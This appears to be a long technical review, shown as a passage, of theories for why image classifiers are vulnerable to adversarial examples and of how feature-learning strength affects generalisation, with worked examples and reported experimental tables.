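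Whether two-layer networks also need that limit remained open until Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU and all other piecewise linear activation functions, up to a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{m \log(C m n d)}}.$$

In the example with 500 neurons and 3,072 dimensions, the logarithm reduces the bound from 10 to about 2, again ignoring constants.

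Earlier proofs counted the possible settings of the weights, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo counts functions instead. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a plane, where the slope jumps. At a typical point on that plane, no other neuron has a crease, so nothing cancels the jump. But the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can jump by at most $2L$. Any network with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore be rewritten with moderate weights, however large the original ones were. If the inputs lie on a sphere, the argument needs at least three dimensions, because on a circle the creases reduce to points and can cancel. Smooth activation functions have no creases, and for them the conjecture is still open at most widths.

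The law holds for every choice of weights, so it applies to random and learned features alike. But it explains less about adversarial examples than its name suggests. It applies only to networks that fit noise in the labels, so it gives no bound if the labels are an exact function of the input. The Lipschitz constant also measures the steepest slope over all inputs, which may be far from any real image, so Dohmatob and Bietti prefer the average slope. Size does not guarantee robustness either, since the networks in Wang and colleagues' theorem are fragile even when they have many more neurons than training examples.

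*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to performance on new data. If a network fits its training labels exactly, a perturbation of length $\delta$ changes its output by at most $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, so the squared loss on perturbed training examples is at most $(\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(f))^2$. On new examples, the loss is at least the variance of the label noise. With a noise variance of 1 and $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(f) = 0.5$, the two losses differ by at least 0.75. A smooth network that has memorised noise can look robust on its training data and do badly on new data, but it would do badly there even without perturbations, because label noise is unpredictable.

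More and colleagues also use a version of the law for arbitrary data, in which the bound grows as $n^{1/d}$. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions that factor is 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative for images.

### Different causes in different regimes

Those who attribute fragility to learned directions can reply that random and lazy networks are special cases. Practitioners seldom use either, and ordinary networks may be fragile for a different reason. The theory is consistent with this, because the damaging direction differs between types of network. In a random network, it is $\sum_j v_j w_j$, which depends on the random draw of the weights. In kernel regression, it depends on the training data and the architecture. With feature averaging, it is the difference between the class averages.

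Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between networks helps to distinguish these explanations. In high dimensions, the damaging directions of two networks with independent random weights are almost perpendicular, so a perturbation that exploits one network's random function should rarely fool the other. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples that transferred, even between networks trained on different images. Leftover randomness can't explain this transfer, but a shared kernel or shared class averages could.

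Fragility also depends on the size of the initial weights. A network with very small initial weights has an output close to zero before training, so it starts without a steep random function, and any fragility must arise during training. In a network with large initial weights that trains lazily, the random function can be the main source of fragility. None of these studies measured how much of an ordinary image classifier's gradient came from the initial random function and how much from training, so their relative importance in practice is unknown.

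Even where learned features cause fragility, they may be more robust than random ones. For inputs of length 55 in 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length about 1 typically changes a random network's classification, while the averaged classifier for ten clusters withstands perturbations of up to about 18. These figures come from different idealised models and omit constants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a network can become more robust by learning features and still fall well short of the best possible radius.

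## The case that fragility comes from the data or from how networks store features

If adversarial examples transfer between networks, the networks must share something. One obvious candidate is the data they learn from, and another is the way they represent inputs after training. Researchers have variously attributed the fragility to brittle patterns in the images, overlaps between stored features, the small part of the input that a network uses, and the size of the region it assigns to each class.

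### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. As for Tsilivis and Kempe, a feature here is a function $\phi$ of the input. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it is useful if $y\,\phi(x)$ is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst small perturbation of every input:

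$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\rho\| \le \delta} y\,\phi(x + \rho)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

Suppose each of an image's 3,072 pixel values equals $0.1y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. A single pixel predicts the label $y$ barely better than chance. But the sum of all the pixels, divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, equals $5.5y$ plus noise of variance 1, so its sign is almost always right. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 against the label changes the $5.5y$ to $-5.5y$ and reverses nearly every prediction, although the shift is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation in each pixel. Ordinary training rewards the use of such a feature because the loss doesn't penalise its brittleness.

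The best-known evidence comes from training on labels that look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

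Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. In a harder version, they always used the next class on the list as the wrong label. A network that relied on what people see in these pictures would then get almost every test image wrong, but accuracy was still 33.4%. The harder version makes it less likely that faint visible traces of the target class explain the result, since those traces would have to outweigh the clearly visible original class.

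Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle patterns from the data. They started from one training image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to a second image, whose label the altered image then received. Since that network relies mainly on robust features, the altered images should contain mainly robust features too. Crawford and colleagues repeated this as well, and compared it with a dataset made in the same way from an ordinary network:

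| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 3/255 per pixel | Accuracy at 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Made from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Made from a robust network | Ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the images do affect robustness. The benefit disappeared under the stronger attack.

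### Attacks that use no predictive feature

Nakkiran objected in 2019 that some adversarial examples are bugs. He designed perturbations that fool one network but leave the predictions of other, identically trained networks unchanged. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on images with this kind of perturbation and wrong labels. Accuracy on ordinary images was no better than guessing, at 11.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random and 7.8% when each was the next class on the list, so the perturbations had added nothing that predicts the label.

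Crawford and colleagues tested how common such bugs are in ordinary attacks. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seed, and averaged their predicted probabilities. They then measured how far a perturbation shifts this average, relative to the typical gap between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a quirk of a single network. The table compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

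| Change per pixel | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: attacks scoring below 0.1 | Sharpness-aware: accuracy | Sharpness-aware: attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most weak attacks on the ordinary network score low, but at the standard strength of 8/255, almost all successful attacks also shift the other networks. So non-robust features account for most of the fragility that benchmarks measure.

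The scores at small sizes are harder to interpret. A weak attack can succeed only on images close to the attacked network's decision boundary. If the other networks are more certain about those images, even a perturbation along a shared feature will hardly change their average. Some of the supposed bugs may therefore be weak versions of the same attack.

Sharpness-aware training provides better evidence for two separate weaknesses. It more than halved the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255. But the smallest perturbation that changed the shared features had a Euclidean length of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The method seems to remove quirks without making the shared features more robust.

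The scores also help explain why the images made from a robust network offered so little protection at 8/255. Only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on these images scored below 0.1, so most of them used predictive features that the images were supposed to lack. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset's features depend partly on how a network processes the images.

Brittle features do not require feature learning, since Tsilivis and Kempe found them among the eigenvectors of fixed kernels. The relabelling experiment does not rule out feature averaging either. In the earlier example of ten orthogonal clusters, five in each class, an attack that changes the component along every centre by $c$ succeeds if $c$ exceeds 0.1. If each attacked input is given the opposite label, the inputs now labelled positive have an average component of $c$ along each positive centre, and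 those now labelled negative have an average of $0.2 - c$. The label-weighted sum therefore points towards the positive centres exactly when $c > 0.1$, which is when the attack works. A second network would then learn the correct classes from these wrong labels, even though the original data allow a robust classifier.

Training on finer labels would distinguish the two explanations. If averaging causes the fragility, training on cluster labels instead of class labels should make a network much more robust on the same images. If brittle patterns in the images cause it, those patterns should still predict the finer labels, and the network should remain fragile. Li, Pan and colleagues found that networks trained on all ten classes were more robust than networks trained on two groups of classes. But the ordinary network in the tables was also trained on all ten classes, and its accuracy at 8/255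 was 0.7%. Averaging within the two groups therefore explains at most part of the fragility on CIFAR-10, unless each class itself contains many clusters.

### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation starts with the number of features a layer has to represent, which may be much larger than its number of neurons. A feature here is a direction in the layer's activations, not in the input. A layer with $m$ neurons has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so it can represent more than $m$ features only if some of their directions overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers per picture.

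Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, so that the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The interference from other features is the sum of their small contributions. It stays small if only a few features are active at a time, as on most natural inputs, but an attacker can activate many at once so that their contributions add up.

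Suppose that three classes share two dimensions, with

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1).$$

The input lists the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. For the input $(1, 0, 0)$, the three outputs are 1, 0 and 0.71, and the network correctly chooses class 1. If the evidence for class 2 rises to 0.42, class 1 still has by far the most evidence and class 3 has none, but the outputs become 1, 0.42 and $1.42/\sqrt2 = 1.004$, so the network chooses class 3. This attack changes only the evidence for class 2, which is neither the right class nor the predicted one. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction alters all three inputs and has a length of 0.36. If the network stored the features in three perpendicular directions, changing the prediction would take a perturbation of length 0.71, which would also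 change the right answer.

The effect depends on how the directions are arranged. If $v_3$ is $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the same altered input gives class 3 an output of only 0.41, and the prediction stays correct. A perturbation should therefore transfer between two networks if their features overlap in the same way. Barsbey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found a tension between structured compressibility and robustness that persists under adversarial training. But the two arrangements above are equally compressed, so compression alone does not determine which attacks succeed.

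### Experiments on interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) scales up this type of example. Its linear networks compress the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions and pick the class with the most evidence. An attack counts as successful only if the correct class stays the same. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

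Stevinson and colleagues then controlled which kinds of evidence tended to appear together. Strong correlations led networks with different random seeds to arrange their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence was independent, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred. This cleanly demonstrates how the structure of data could make adversarial examples transferable. They also report that attacks found by gradient steps closely match their formula for the best attack, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is less informative, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two outputs.

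For photographs, they inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, an image network built on the same design as most language models. The overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack on one class would disturb the outputs for the others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrow layer itself produces part of this correlation, because in two dimensions a push from one class towards another largely fixes the changes in all the other outputs. A related and more interesting result came without a narrow layer, when stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

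But wider layers did not make the image networks much more robust:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 2/255 | Accuracy on noisy or blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues take the contrast between the last two columns as a sign that adversarial fragility is not simply a lack of capacity. The table also fits poorly with their own explanation. The average overlap between classes was about five times as large with two dimensions as with ten, yet accuracy under attack hardly changed. As a share of clean accuracy, it was slightly higher in the narrowest network. Interference in the layer they controlled therefore seems to have little effect on how often attacks succeed, though interference in earlier layers could still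 be responsible. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial fragility. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. It stores more features when each one is active less often. Across 30 such networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and overlaps between features were on average twice as large in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

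Nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing a real network's robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary, and should make larger errors when the features overlap more. The errors were smaller for more robust networks. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, though a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

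The theory of brittle features suggests another reason for the smaller errors, though Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of one. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore features that an attacker can easily reverse. The network then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less and are easier to reconstruct. In that case, reduced superposition would be a by-product of robustness, not its cause.

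Superposition does not need feature learning either, because a random layer with fewer neurons than features also represents those features in overlapping directions. But without learning there is no reason to expect two networks to have the same overlaps, so superposition explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks only if the features are learned. Fragility from interference should disappear if every layer has enough dimensions for its features, whereas fragility from feature averaging persists however many dimensions or neurons there are. The results in the table above look more like feature averaging, although they vary only one layer.

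### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who like Gorton and Lewis works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and other researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026). Much of that evidence came from neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape found in both, and says the image network InceptionV1 has over a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by different objects.

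He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

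Mowshowitz considers this important but overstated, and warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90% in the share of neurons we can interpret. The 1.7% figure matches a count in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, where GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. That count used a stricter test and a much older model than the 90% figure.

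The title of that post suggests a distinction between neurons with several meanings and superposition, which is the claim that a whole layer has more features than dimensions. Each neuron may respond to only one concept while the layers it reads from and writes to still represent features as overlapping directions. In some cases the overlap is unavoidable. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses between more than 128,000 possible next tokens using 4,096 numbers, and 128,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions.

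Cammarata's argument doesn't rule out the interference mechanism, but it weakens the mechanism's explanation of why adversarial perturbations look like noise. Gorton and Lewis say they look this way because an attack pushes on many features that have nothing in common except overlapping directions. If features mostly share neurons because they are similar, attacks that exploit the overlap should push on related features, and the noise-like look needs another explanation.

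### Using too little of the input

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) traces fragility to another kind of compression. A digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to 10 outputs, so it discards most of what distinguishes one image from another, and an attacker only has to change the small part that remains. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea by comparing neural networks with the best possible classifier.

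Suppose $d$ training inputs each have $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and each belongs to a different class. Any two are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands perturbations of these inputs up to about half that distance, $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is about 39 when $d = 3{,}072$.

Now consider a linear network with output $p_i \cdot x$ for class $i$, and suppose that it fits the data exactly:

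$$p_i \cdot x_i = 1, \qquad p_i \cdot x_j = 0 \ \text{ for all } j \neq i.$$

The vector $p_i$ must be perpendicular to the other $d - 1$ inputs, which leaves only one direction, $q_i$. Because $q_i$ depends only on the other inputs, the component $q_i \cdot x_i$ is a standard normal number, typically of size 1 or less, even though $x_i$ has length about $\sqrt d$. Removing this component reduces the output for the correct class from 1 to 0. Gao and colleagues prove that a slightly different perturbation, whose length does not grow with $d$, also raises the output for another class to 1. The network's robust radius is therefore smaller than the best possible one by a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

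They extend the result to deeper linear networks and to two classes with $2^{d-1}$ inputs each. In the two-class problem, every input is a sum of $d$ random vectors with plus or minus signs, and the label is the last vector's sign. The network can again use only the part of the last vector perpendicular to all the others. Across 18 trained networks with $d = 12$, the ratio of the network's robust radius to the best one averaged 0.36, compared with a predicted average of 0.33.

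For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare moving an image in a straight line towards the nearest image of another class with following the gradient of $g$, the difference between the two classes' outputs. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the gradient and the straight line. Per unit of distance, $g$ changes by $\|\nabla g\| \cos\theta$ along the line and by the full $\|\nabla g\|$ along the gradient. If the gradient has the same length everywhere, an attacker who follows it needs to move only $|\cos\theta|$ times as far to change $g$ by the same amount.

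They tested this with Inception-ResNet-v2 on four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, each paired with its nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. Their benchmark was half the distance between the two photographs in each pair, which they treat as the best possible robust radius.

| Photograph | Half the distance | Length of attack | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5.8 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
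| 2 | 80 | 5.8 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 97 | 5.9 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 86 | 5.8 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

The predictions are accurate to within about a factor of two, but the angle does not explain their accuracy. In three of the four cases, the cosine averaged between 0.002 and 0.004 along the line, so the simple argument predicts attacks at least 20 times shorter than the real ones. The published prediction also weights each point on the line by the length of the gradient there, which must be far greater along the line than at the original photograph. Assuming a constant gradient between real images is therefore badly wrong.

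Half the distance between two photographs is also a doubtful standard, because the distance includes differences in background, lighting and pose. Two pictures of the same spaniel in different places may be just as far apart. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with handwritten digits by erasing part of a 7 until a network classified it as a 1, so that the two images differed only in the relevant stroke. Most of the gap disappears with this fairer comparison. Attacks on five 7s needed between 25% and 82% of half the distance, whereas the figure would be about 4% if the factor for linear networks, $1/\sqrt d$, applied to 784 pixels.

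Feature compression does not depend on feature learning. The theorem holds for any linear network with the required outputs, however it got its weights, and the angle argument uses only the final function. That argument includes the averaged classifier as a special case. The cosine of the angle between the classifier's gradient and the line from a positive centre to a negative one is $\sqrt{2/K}$. For ten clusters this is 0.45, which equals the ratio of the classifier's robust radius (0.32) to the best possible radius (0.71).

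The two explanations still make different predictions about dimension. With averaging, the ratio depends on the number of clusters, so adding dimensions while keeping the same clusters should not change it. In the theorem on compression, the number of directions the network must ignore grows with $d$, and the ratio falls as $1/\sqrt d$. An experiment that varied the dimension and the number of clusters separately could distinguish the two explanations.

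### Regions that fill the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study networks that classify images with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including those that no person would recognise. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes this threshold.

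They measure the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10. For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the inputs that it confidently assigns to a class have a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet the figure is over 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs.

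A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this by modelling the class as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a typical radius $R$. Its average squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2.$$

Each coordinate of the gap between the image and the centre of the ellipsoid has a variance of 1/6. The whole gap remains in the $D - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, while the ellipsoid covers some or all of it in the other directions. In the simulation with $D = 3072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, which corresponds to a fall in distance from about 22 to 7. A perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel has a length of only 1.7, so the toy model explains why classes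 are closer than expected but not why perturbations this small can change the class.

The main test used 18 networks for CIFAR-10 with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, and those classes were further from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs and deer, while samples from less robust networks mostly looked like noise.

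The correlation is clear, but the sampling method may produce much of it. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to the noise is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples are still almost pure noise and have nearly the same ratio. If it is robust, the noise has to change much more, and the samples come to share patterns. The measured dimension therefore partly measures how far an input has to move, so we should expect it to correlate with robustness. The region itself has all 3,072 dimensions even for the most robust network, because the output is continuous and a small enough change in any direction keeps a point inside the region.

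A classifier can also assign a large region of input space to each class without being fragile. Suppose the inputs of two classes lie close to two points that are $\sqrt2$ apart, and a linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. Each class then takes up about half of the input space, whatever its dimension, yet the robust radius is about 0.71, the largest possible. Robustness on real images depends on how close the boundary comes to them, which the size of the region does not determine. Salvatore and colleagues have evidence that more robust networks reject more noise, but not that rejecting noise would by itself make a network robust.

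This explanation does not require feature learning, because a random linear function also divides the whole input space into two large regions. It gives no reason to expect different images to share a perturbation, since another class is close to each image in nearly every direction, whereas feature averaging predicts that one perturbation, along the difference between the class averages, causes almost every image to be misclassified.

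CLIP provides some evidence that fragility does not require coarse labels. It learns from captions instead of a few broad classes, so the theorems on averaging do not directly apply to it, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP strongly matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, and that images matched to a string of random letters had about the same ratio.

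## Does stronger feature learning always generalise better?

Several groups have found that too much feature learning lowers test accuracy when the training set is limited. With unlimited data, however, experiments mostly support the view of many theorists that a network generalises better the more strongly it learns features. The main theoretical support for this view comes from tasks with a simple hidden structure.

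### Where the belief comes from

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. It predicts $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$, as linear regression does, but gradient descent acts on weights $p_i$ and $q_i$ with

$$\beta_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2,$$

which all start at the same size $\epsilon$. If there are fewer examples than coefficients, many choices of $\beta$ fit the data, and $\epsilon$ determines which one training finds. Large initial weights lead to the fit with the smallest $\sum_i \beta_i^2$, as in a kernel method. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, training approaches the fit with the smallest $\sum_i |\beta_i|$, which tends to have few nonzero coefficients.

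Suppose the only training example requires $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$. Large initial weights lead to $(0.8, 0.4)$ and tiny ones to $(1, 0)$. These solutions differ because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. With tiny initial weights, both coefficients start at a scale of $\epsilon^2$ and grow exponentially, the first at twice the rate of the second. By the time the first reaches 1, the second is only about $\epsilon$.

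This preference helps when few coefficients matter. If $r$ of $d$ coefficients are relevant, training from small initial weights needs about $r \log d$ examples, while training from large ones needs about $d$. For 5 relevant coefficients out of 10,000, that is about 46 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. The kernel lower bounds for single-index targets also suggest an advantage for feature learning. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a version of XOR with one region of inputs missing from the training set, and only those in the feature-learning regime gave the right answers in that region.

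Woodworth and colleagues expected networks to do best at the edge of the feature-learning regime, where the initial weights are just small enough for the network to generalise well. Smaller weights take longer to grow, and reaching the sparse limit in this model may require an exponentially small $\epsilon$.

### Unlimited data

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, tested whether stronger feature learning always generalises better on a wide range of networks, including ResNets and vision transformers. They divided each network's output by a factor $\gamma$, so a larger $\gamma$ means stronger feature learning, and varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$. Most of the training data came from very large synthetic versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the networks could train on fresh images at every step.

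Networks with a large $\gamma$ usually matched or beat those with $\gamma = 1$ if they trained for long enough. Increasing $\gamma$ past some point brought little further gain, but it did not reduce accuracy. An intermediate $\gamma$ looked best when networks trained for too few steps, but this advantage disappeared with longer training.

Networks with a large $\gamma$ take longer to train. For a network with $L$ layers of weights, the largest stable learning rate grows as $\gamma^{2/L}$, while the smallest one that makes noticeable progress in $T$ steps grows as $\gamma/T$. Training therefore needs at least about $\gamma^{1 - 2/L}$ steps. With four layers, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 10,000 multiplies this minimum by 100. An experimenter who gives every network the same number of steps can easily mistake slow training for poor generalisation.

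### An intermediate optimum

Yeom, Ha and Lee, in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (ICML 2026), guarded against this mistake by training networks until they had fitted their data. They used VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each combination of output multiplier and learning rate, they trained three networks for 80 epochs, by which point test accuracy had already peaked, and kept the combination only if all three exceeded 99% training accuracy.

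In every network, an intermediate multiplier gave the best test accuracy. In one case on CIFAR-100, the default multiplier of 1 reached 53.57% with its best learning rate, while a multiplier of $2^{-4}$ reached 59.76%, so tuning only the learning rate would have missed a gain of about six percentage points. The best setting has stronger feature learning than the default, which supports the common belief that stronger feature learning generalises better, but only up to a point, because even smaller multipliers did worse.

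For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the output multiplier is the inverse of the softmax temperature, which controls how confident the predicted probabilities are. *Temperature check* (2020) had already found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends strongly on the temperature and that the best value varies with the architecture.

Yeom and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the task. They used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, to make 10,000 small pictures of ten dog breeds, and trained on 8,000 of them. They set all but 32, 64 or 128 of the random numbers to zero to control how many ways the pictures could vary. The more ways the pictures could vary, the more accuracy a network lost by using a multiplier other than the best one. They also tried stopping training at the lowest validation loss on the pictures made with 128 nonzero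 numbers, and the best multiplier stayed the same.

All these networks were trained with plain SGD, without data augmentation, weight decay or a learning rate schedule. Augmentation in particular gives a network more varied examples, which might shift the optimum or shrink the gain, so the six-point figure may not hold in ordinary practice.

### Over-alignment and over-fitting

To explain the optimum, Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-layer ReLU network on two classes of inputs,

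$$x = y \kappa s + \sigma z,$$

where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, $s$ is a direction of length one, $\kappa$ is the strength of the signal and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The best classifier uses the sign of $s \cdot x$. As in Min and colleagues' work, they assume that training inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one otherwise.

Early in training, under the alignment equation, each living positive neuron turns towards the mean of the positive training inputs, $\bar x$. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the neurons get to the direction of $\bar x$ before the loss starts to fall. In the theory, the remaining angle shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the later fitting phase hardly changes it. The positive neurons together act as a linear predictor $\hat w$, which therefore ends up inside a cone $H(\epsilon)$ around $\bar x$ that is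 narrower for smaller initial weights.

Let $E(w)$ be the test error of a predictor with direction $w$, and $E^*$ the lowest possible error. Yeom and colleagues split the excess error into two parts:

$$E(\hat w) - E^* = \underbrace{\min_{v \in H(\epsilon)} E(v) - E^*}_{\text{over-alignment}} + \underbrace{E(\hat w) - \min_{v \in H(\epsilon)} E(v)}_{\text{over-fitting}}.$$

Over-alignment is the error that remains even with the best direction in the cone. It arises because $\bar x$ contains the average noise of the training inputs and so differs from $s$, the right direction. If the cone is too narrow to include $s$, the network cannot reach it. A cone wide enough to include $s$ removes this error but lets $\hat w$ fit more of the noise in individual examples.

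The angle $\varphi$ between $\bar x$ and $s$ depends on the number $n_+$ of positive examples:

$$\tan \varphi \approx \frac{\sigma}{\kappa} \sqrt{\frac{d}{n_+}}.$$

Their simulation uses $\kappa = 1.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 128$. The lowest possible error with these values is 6.7%. A predictor that points exactly along $\bar x$ has the following typical errors.

| Positive examples | Angle between $\bar x$ and $s$ | Test error |
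|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56.5° | 20.4% |
| 250 | 25.5° | 8.8% |
| 2,500 | 8.6° | 6.9% |

With abundant data, $\bar x$ converges to the right direction, over-alignment disappears and the best initial scale tends to zero. This would reconcile the theory with Atanasov and colleagues' results. Yeom and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the best output multiplier, and this limit falls as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on the generated dogs, the best multiplier fell roughly as predicted as $n$ grew.

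### Does the explanation fit its own model?

The theorem gives only an upper bound on over-fitting, so a minimum in the bound at an intermediate scale does not prove that the error has one too.

In this data model, there is reason to doubt that stronger feature learning generalises better. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so $\bar x$ contains all the information that the positive examples provide about $s$. If all directions of $s$ are equally likely beforehand, no other direction computed from those examples has a lower error on average. A wider cone may contain $s$, but the positive examples contain no information beyond $\bar x$ for locating it. On average, over-fitting must therefore raise the error by at least as much as the wider cone lowers it.

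Yeom and colleagues' simulation showed the lowest error at an intermediate scale, but it used only 50 training examples and did not enforce the condition on inner products, so the positive neurons may also have learned from negative examples. Averaging over both classes would reduce the typical error from 20.4% to about 15%.

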